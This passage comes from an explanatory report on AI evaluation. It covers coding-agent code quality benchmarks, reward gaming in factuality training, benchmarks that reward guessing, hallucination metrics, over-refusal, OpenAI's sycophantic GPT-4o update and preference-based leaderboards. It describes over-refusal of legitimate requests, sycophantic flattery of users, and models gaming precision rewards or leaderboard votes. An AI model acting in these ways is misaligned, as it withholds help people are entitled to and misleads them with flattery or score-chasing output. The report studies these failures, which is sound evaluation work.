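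Of the 483 results, 64 (13%) passed the ordinary tests but failed the structural check. These were about 27% of the results that worked. The structural checks are narrow, and some just search the code for particular words. A reviewer might also reasonably accept four one-line copies of such a simple function.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses more general measures and tracks them as a program grows. In each of its 36 problems, an agent builds a program and then extends it in stages, called *checkpoints*, with 196 checkpoints across all the problems. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, and later has to add other languages and more complex kinds of search. An agent that wrote its first version only for Python will have to rework it. The agent always continues from its own earlier code and never sees the tests.

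The first measure, *structural erosion*, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It relies on *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function, which increases with every "if" or loop. Each function gets a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

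Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20, and two 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5. The masses are 200, 25 and 25, so erosion is 200/250, or 0.8. If the agent split the large function into four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 5, erosion would fall to zero. This would usually make the code easier to work with, but an agent could also score zero by cutting a tangled function into arbitrary pieces.

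The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, the main function of a program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The model had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one helper function for all of them.

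Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' programs with 473 open-source Python projects, presumably written mostly by people. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the open-source projects, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. The verbosity comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because the list of wasteful patterns came partly from observing agents' code. The open-source projects had also had years of maintenance, while the agents were told only to solve the problem and keep track of the software their code depended on. Even so, erosion increased in only 53% of the open-source projects over their sampled histories.

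This deterioration happens as one program grows, so it isn't evidence that training made models worse. Comparing successive models is more relevant to that question. The table shows the share of checkpoints at which a model's program passed every test, including the tests from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
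| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

OpenAI's later models wrote less eroded and less verbose code, and mostly passed more checkpoints. Anthropic's later models got slightly worse on both measures of structure without passing more checkpoints. Companies change many things between models, so the table can't show what caused either pattern. But the results don't fit the idea that code structure always gets worse as companies push for higher test scores.

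Instructions that listed bad habits to avoid led to cleaner code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, which is below the average for the open-source projects, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. However, the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote much cleaner code with these instructions and passed exactly as many checkpoints as before. Some models may therefore lose some correctness when they write better-structured code, although GPT-5.5's difference of 11 checkpoints between two sets of runs could partly be chance. The code started out cleaner with these instructions, but in most cases it still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next.

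### Building on another author's code

Low erosion and verbosity are useful only if they make code easier to change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by having agents build on existing code. The researchers took problems from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks and deleted the contents of the relevant functions. An agent wrote the missing code, and the researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests of the original behaviour and didn't already solve the benchmark problem. They then gave an agent the original benchmark problem twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human-written code.

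Both starting points passed the same tests of existing behaviour, so a grader that used only those tests would have rated them equal. The table shows the change in success rate on the second task, in percentage points, when the agent built on agent code instead of human code.

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
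| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success rates were lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 points. Some of these differences mean very little. The FeatBench figures cover only 16 tasks, so 6.2 points is a single task, and the scores on SWE-Bench Multilingual imply that every difference there is also one task. The agents also attempted each task only once from each starting point. Better evidence comes from the 454 cases, across all models and benchmarks, in which an agent succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. The agent succeeded from the human code in 64% of these cases, compared with about 50% if it made no difference who wrote the code.

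The design may favour human code for reasons other than its quality. Developers wrote the tests for the second task while working on the human version, so those tests may depend on details of how that version behaves. Models may also have seen the human code in training. The experiment measures how well agents can extend the code, which may differ from how well people can.

Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted which starting point would succeed. Differences in cyclomatic complexity, number of lines and two other standard measures did not predict the result, but a difference in how the code handled unexpected input did. When the agent's version differed from the human one in this way, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, the agent's code might reject an input that the human code accepted, or return an empty value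 where the human code reported an error. The agent in METR's string-slicing task added checks of this sort, which METR treated only as unnecessary code.

Most of the difference remains unexplained. A language-model judge traced a failure directly to changed input handling in only about a fifth of the cases it examined. On agent code, larger edits during the second task were also correlated with failure, but they may be a sign of difficulty rather than a cause of failure.

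These results are a reason not to treat low complexity as proof that code is easy to extend, but they don't show that complexity is harmless. Two versions of the same few functions usually have similar complexity, so this experiment would have had trouble detecting the effect of a main function that had grown to 240 lines.

### Criteria written by maintainers

Another approach is to ask maintainers what they would reject and turn their answers into checks. The company Cognition built a benchmark this way, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain. They spent over 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version, or over 6,000 hours in total. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure such products.

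Each task has a rubric that combines several kinds of checks. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. Others limit which files the agent may edit, or have a language model assess readability. The rubric's author looks for gaps by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and by checking that an unusual but valid solution passes.

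The maintainer marks some criteria as *blockers*, meaning that failing any one would prevent a merge. A submission that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other submission scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Meeting many minor criteria therefore can't make up for a serious fault, although it can when a rubric reward simply adds up the criteria.

One task asks for a new function, LOG_WARNING, that a program should use for all its warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the other lines straight to the standard error stream, where the function also sends its output. The user sees the same text either way, so testing the output doesn't reveal the difference. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the file and the rest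 would still appear on the screen, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

This fault is specific and easy to check once an expert has pointed it out, but anticipating it took expertise. Treating it as a blocker was also one maintainer's judgement, and another might have accepted the same code with a comment. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

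The latest version is Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026). It has larger tasks from more projects, and more blockers per task. It also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For instance, if a bug report mentions one part of the program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
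|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% |

The share of submissions that clear every blocker is at least as high as the score, because those submissions can still lose marks on minor criteria. A score of 45.5% therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the submissions. Scores from different versions, or from the easier and harder subsets of the first version, aren't comparable because the tasks and criteria differ.

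Thoroughness criteria are hard to separate from one of the faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, where hidden tests enforced requirements that the task description left out. Both penalise a model for missing a requirement it was not given. They differ in whether a competent developer could have worked out the requirement from the code, which is a matter of judgement. Cognition reports that it audited the prompts, reference solutions and criteria more strictly for the new version, and that 80% of its reference solutions differ from the changes the projects originally merged.

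Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Cognition said at the benchmark's launch that it had no current plans to publish the tasks, in order to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists scores on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, but they come from Cognition's own leaderboard and so aren't independent confirmation. Lu and colleagues also describe one of their main accuracy figures in two ways. They write that FrontierCode wrongly accepts solutions at an 81% lower rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and elsewhere that it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks".

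Cognition's results include something close to a comparison before and after training. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning on coding. SWE-2 scores 6.2 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0, and it also scored higher on the three other coding benchmarks that Cognition reported in September. More training on code therefore raised a score that includes maintainers' criteria, although a simple version of the argument about unmeasured qualities might have implied that the score would fall. This is limited evidence about training on tests alone, because the reward may also have covered code quality. A FrontierCode score also depends heavily on whether the code works, so the whole gain could have come from fewer malfunctions, with no improvement in readability.

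## Chat models tuned on accuracy, refusal and user approval

Companies that train chat models can't test an answer by running it like a program, so they rely on partial measures, such as whether the answer's claims are true, whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether users like the result.

### Precision and coverage

Suppose a complete answer to a question needs 20 facts. One answer makes 20 claims, 18 of them correct, and another makes only 5, all correct. Every correct claim is one of the needed facts. An answer's *factual precision* is the share of its claims that are correct, and its *coverage* is the share of the needed facts that it contains.

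| | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| Short answer | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% |

A grader that looks only at precision will score the short answer higher, even though it leaves out three-quarters of what the reader needed. Precision is also easier to measure than coverage. The grader can look up each claim in the answer, but to calculate coverage it needs the list of 20 facts, which isn't in the answer. Omissions in medical advice were hard to grade for the same reason.

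Precision can favour short answers because models are more likely to be right about some facts than others, and leaving out the doubtful ones raises precision. If all the claims a model could make were equally likely to be right, its average precision would be the same at any length. Suppose instead that a model can make ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right and ten that are each 75% likely. If it makes all 20, it averages 85% precision and 17 correct facts. If it leaves out the doubtful ten, it averages 95% precision but only 9.5 correct facts.

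### Training on precision

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train on precision. They started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model decide whether the evidence supports each claim. They evaluated the trained models on six sets of questions that call for long answers, such as biographies. They also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's.

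In the first method, the model wrote ten answers to each question and learned to imitate the most precise one. The second method added training on pairs of answers, one more precise than the other. More precise answers tend to be shorter, which could have taught the model to shorten its answers, so the researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The remaining versions replaced the training on pairs with reinforcement learning, using various rewards.

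| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reward for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reward for precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reward for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Reward for all three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
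| Reward for all three, with ten times the weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Imitation reduced the number of supported claims in the model's answers by a quarter, although GPT-4o judged the shorter answers about as good as the originals. With pairs of similar length, the model kept its level of detail, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time.

Rewarding precision alone cut the number of unsupported claims per answer from 22.1 to 10.1 and raised the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. A reward for detail improved both factual measures but made GPT-4o's overall verdict even worse. Chen and colleagues found that the models were adding true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration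 law.

The researchers also report that models rewarded only for factuality learned to write much shorter answers, which doesn't match the table. The exact reward may explain the difference. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, it was:

reward = F / (T + 1)

The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5. In the 20-fact example, the short answer scores 5/6, or 0.83, and the long one scores 18/21, or 0.86, so this version of precision ranks them correctly.

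The relevance reward fixed most of the problem. A language model compared each new answer with one from a reference model, and the new answer earned a small bonus if the language model judged it better overall. This lowered precision by 1.6 points compared with rewarding precision alone, and raised the preference rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The result still depended on the reward weights, and the preference rate fell below 50% again when detail counted for ten times as much.

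These results compare the same model before and after training, so they show that optimising precision made the answers less useful, at least in GPT-4o's judgement. No people checked the answers, partly because checking one long answer costs an estimated $4. The successful reward also came from a language model comparing whole answers, as GPT-4o did in the evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what such judges have in common. None of the measures is coverage. The count of supported claims includes irrelevant ones. An existing estimate of coverage divides the number of supported claims by the typical number of claims for that set of questions, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it can exceed 100%.

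*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds similar protections by combining factual checks with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. A length penalty makes more sense with a reward that encourages long answers, as the medical rubrics did, than with one that measures only precision.

### Rewarding guesses

Many benchmarks count correct answers and treat a wrong answer the same as no answer, so they don't measure false claims. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam without negative marking, where students do best by guessing whenever they are unsure. They define a *hallucination* as a plausible falsehood. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

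Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. It can reliably answer 60 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it declines to answer those 40, it scores 60 and gives no false answers. If it guesses, on average it scores 64 and gives 36 false answers. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice when a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero.

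They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including IFEval and SWE-bench, score this way. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

Their remedy is to tell the model in the question how confident it should be before answering, and to set the penalty for mistakes to match. If the confidence threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that has probability p of being right then expects to score:

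p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering therefore raises the expected score only when p is greater than the threshold t. The penalty for a mistake is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but that matches a threshold of two-thirds.) Kalai and colleagues want developers to add these penalties to the main benchmarks. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests would have little effect while most other scores still reward guessing.

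The proof shows what a model should do to maximise such a score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks caused the hallucinations in current models, and the paper includes no training experiment. The paper also gives a different reason why hallucinations arise in the first place. Before any training on tasks, a model learns from a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. On this account, scoring helps to explain why later training doesn't remove the errors.

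Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training on right answers can lower factual precision. They compared two models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. Average precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. They suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning had focused on mathematics and code and neglected factual accuracy. But the companies changed several things between the models in each pair, so the comparison can't show which change lowered precision. GPT-4o also chose the reasoning models' answers more often, by 55% to 45% and 68% to 32%, so a reader who relied on overall preference would have missed the extra errors.

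### A perfect hallucination rate

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark that penalises wrong guesses. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. The model has no access to search and receives an instruction to answer only if it is confident. Another language model then classifies each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and two further measures:

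hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would give no wrong answers, so its hallucination rate would be 0%. Its accuracy would also be 0%. Its index score would be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out this limitation and add that no real model came close to declining everything. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

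Very small models can nevertheless do extremely well on the hallucination rate alone. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in the results that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, published before the October 2026 revision. The model's name indicates that it has about a billion parameters. It must have declined or partly answered 99% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The most accurate model at that time was Claude Fable 5.1, at 67%.

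The October revision removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both the index (67) and accuracy (79%). The 12-point difference means the model answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate must be roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

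A high hallucination rate therefore doesn't always mean that a model makes many false statements. An imaginary model that answers 20% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 20% would make more false statements than Claude Fable 5.2. It would fail 80% of the questions and give a false answer to a fifth of those, which is 16% of the total. When it answered, it would be right only 56% of the time, compared with about 87% for Claude Fable 5.2. The hallucination rate is a good measure of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but someone who wants to know how often to expect a false answer needs the accuracy too.

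*KGHaluBench* (2026) includes two models that differ mainly in how often they decline to answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a satisfactory description of the subject on 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma fewer than 3%. Llama's caution is an improvement here because it gave as many correct answers as Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which the paper describes as a severe limit on a model's usefulness.

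Developers can adjust this balance in training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Among leading models, too, the hallucination rate can fall without reducing accuracy. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The newer model may still have declined some questions it could have answered, because a gain in knowledge could hide the resulting loss of accuracy.

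OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra look very different. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%, and OpenAI later changed the metric again. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis found a large improvement from one model to the next, but rates of 2% and 51% can't be measuring the same thing. A hallucination rate depends on which questions the evaluator asks and what the evaluator divides by, even though false statements may be easy to count.

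### Refusing too much

Chat models also decline requests that they could fulfil, because the answer might help someone do harm. Developers can count harmful answers by sending a model dangerous requests and checking how often it complies, since the correct response to each is clear in advance. To count needless refusals, or *over-refusals*, they need harmless requests that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones, and someone has to judge that each is harmless. In everyday use, people can point to a harmful answer, but a user who gets a needless refusal may just give up.

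A model that refuses everything gets full marks on a test that contains only dangerous requests. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a similar problem with abstention. One of its tests has 100 questions that the model should decline, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. On a separate test that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions, an instruction to decline when evidence was missing eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The instruction also made both models decline 10% of the questions they should have answered, which the first test could not have detected.

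Tests of over-refusal include both safe and unsafe requests, so a model does well only if it can tell them apart. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a running computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts.

Signal detection theory can describe the trade-off. Harmful requests are the signal, and a refusal is a "yes". The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose a model faces 10,000 borderline requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and separates the two kinds with a d′ of 3. If it refuses 95% of the harmful requests, it will also refuse about 9% of the harmless ones. If its developer makes it strict enough to refuse 99%, it will refuse 25% of the harmless ones. The stricter model gives 40 fewer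 harmful answers and refuses about 1,460 more harmless requests.

That is probably worthwhile for instructions on making a biological weapon but probably not for advice on picking a lock, because a harmful answer about locks could do much less damage. A developer that measures only the harmful answers will count the 40 and not the 1,460. Better training can also improve both figures. With a d′ of 4, the model could refuse 99% of the harmful requests and only about 5% of the harmless ones.

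OpenAI tried to improve both safety and helpfulness with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse based on the request. The new method, *safe-completion* training, scores the answer instead. It penalises harmful content and otherwise rewards helpfulness, so a partial answer or a safe alternative can earn credit. OpenAI reported that this made answers both safer and more helpful than refusal training did, especially for requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The company ran these comparisons itself, but they are evidence that a reward covering both safety and helpfulness can reduce the trade-off between them.

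Newer models still refuse some legitimate requests. In IatroBench, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a psychiatrist the dose-reduction schedule that it withheld from the patient, so the model had the information and its refusal depended on who was asking. Gringras chose this case for its difficulty, so it can't show whether such refusals have become more or less common overall.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model would review code for security flaws but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, programs that show that a flaw is real. Attackers can use these programs, but defenders need them to confirm which flaws are serious. OpenAI set a strict threshold at first, knowing that it would block some legitimate users, and said it would loosen its safeguards in the following weeks to allow more defensive work.

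### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

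OpenAI published two explanations in 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) described the training and the tests in more detail.

OpenAI trains each update with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believed that together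 they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful in combination. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has 15% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.755 to 0.645. If three changes each shift 15% of the weight towards user approval, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.735 to 0.665. OpenAI has not published the actual weights.

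OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it. The *offline evaluations*, which run a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In *A/B tests*, ratings and usage from a small number of users suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

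None of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. A few testers had a vague sense that something was wrong with the update, but its scores were good. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The measure of user approval missed a specific defect, flattery. Once someone has described flattery, an evaluator can test for it, for instance by asking the model about the same poor business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and comparing the replies. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process after the withdrawal. The defect had gone unmeasured because nobody had made testing for it a condition of release, and it could be measured without solving the general problem of judging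 overall quality.

The testers' unease is some evidence that people can notice a fault in a model's overall behaviour before they can name it. But the users in the A/B tests also judged the model as a whole, and they approved of it. The testers' expertise may explain the difference, since they had spent much more time with the model and knew OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. It is also unclear how reliable such warnings are in general, because OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

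OpenAI compared the new version with the old one in use, concluded that the new one was worse, and withdrew it even though its own measures favoured the update. This is strong evidence of a decline, but there is weaker evidence about how large the decline was and what caused it. Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic either version was, and OpenAI described its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. It reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal, so the new reward may have caused most of the problem or only part of it.

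A sycophancy test can stop a bad release, but it doesn't remove the reason training produces flattery. Kalai and colleagues argue that a single test can stop a model from beginning too many answers with "Certainly", because other scores barely depend on how an answer opens. Flattery is harder to remove as long as it raises user ratings, which count in both training and A/B tests. Guessing persists in a similar way when most benchmarks reward it. OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is its testers' judgement.

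## Evaluations that judge the whole piece of work

An evaluator can ask people to compare finished pieces of work and say which is better, instead of checking each piece against a list of faults. A fault that nobody thought to list can still count if the judges notice it. But the result is also a proxy for quality, since it records what certain judges prefer under certain conditions. Developers can train and select models to win those preferences.

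### Comparing AI work with professionals' work

In September 2025 OpenAI released a benchmark of this kind for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product the professional made, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. One request is for a stage plan for a five-piece touring band, showing every microphone and loudspeaker. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

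Another expert from the same occupation grades each task by looking at the request and the files, then ranking two or more unlabelled products. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that the graders used detailed rubrics, so their judgements may not be strictly holistic. But each comparison produces a single preference, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that graders often considered style and relevance as well as correctness.

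In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases, the highest share for any model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives later figures of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The results tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 don't include GDPval.

Once most models beat the professional, comparing them with the professional is less useful for finding the best model. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* instead compares models with each other on the 220 published tasks, using a panel of language-model judges rather than experts. The top three models are Claude Opus 5.5 with 1,866 points, Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856, but they are effectively tied because each score has a margin of error of about 25 points.

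### Agreement and cost

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same work:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on average. An automated grader that OpenAI built from GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader beat chance by only about three-quarters as much as the experts did. It was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the paper links to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

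Agreement was highest for weak models, partly because their work is easier to tell from a professional's and partly by chance. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked it at random that often would agree 78% of the time.

Each comparison took over an hour. For the main results, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. Anyone who uses the models at work needs a similar amount of time to review each result. GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times faster than a professional. But if a professional reviewed each result for 109 minutes (the average in the study) and redid the 61% that weren't better than human work, the whole process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

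### What a preference leaves out

A preference doesn't record how much better the winner was or how bad the loser was. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures in the comparisons it lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", the category for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, and 26% were "bad". In roughly half, the experts judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% they judged it better. Two models could have the same win rate even if one made catastrophic mistakes far more often.

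Presentation also affects the verdicts. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. The Decoder (2025) argues that neat formatting can win points even when the content is no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text. The evidence is mixed because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations.

When the researchers gave GPT-5 new instructions, mostly about checking its layout, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of the changes fixed real defects, such as the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs. Good presentation is also part of overall quality, but a developer could raise a model's GDPval score somewhat without improving its analysis.

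### Rankings from public votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website, launched in 2023, where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It is far cheaper than GDPval because the voters are volunteers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the votes become a ranking. Average win rates would favour models that faced weak opponents, so the site uses the same kind of statistical model that schools use for comparative judgement to find the scores that best explain all the votes. On the usual scale, a model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

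This method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as other comparisons link them and the mix of prompts stays much the same. Singh and colleagues simulated four models as the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. When they withdrew one model halfway through, the final ranking changed.

A voter may not know whether an answer is true, and a long, well-formatted answer can look more competent. Surge AI examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer invented a detail about what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. Random votes would produce about the same rate of disagreement, so taken literally, the figure means that the votes had no relation to Surge AI's view of quality. The company sells data and evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It also says that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick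 for the leaderboard, and that this version, when asked the time, produced bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer.

An evaluator can correct for style by adding it to the model of the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × d))

Here a and b are the two models' scores, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and g is the effect of length, which the evaluator estimates from all the votes. Suppose g is 0.5 for every 100 words. If A and B have equal scores but A's answers are 200 words longer, A will win 73% of the votes. An uncorrected ranking would put A well ahead, while the corrected ranking would show a tie. The evaluator can add similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

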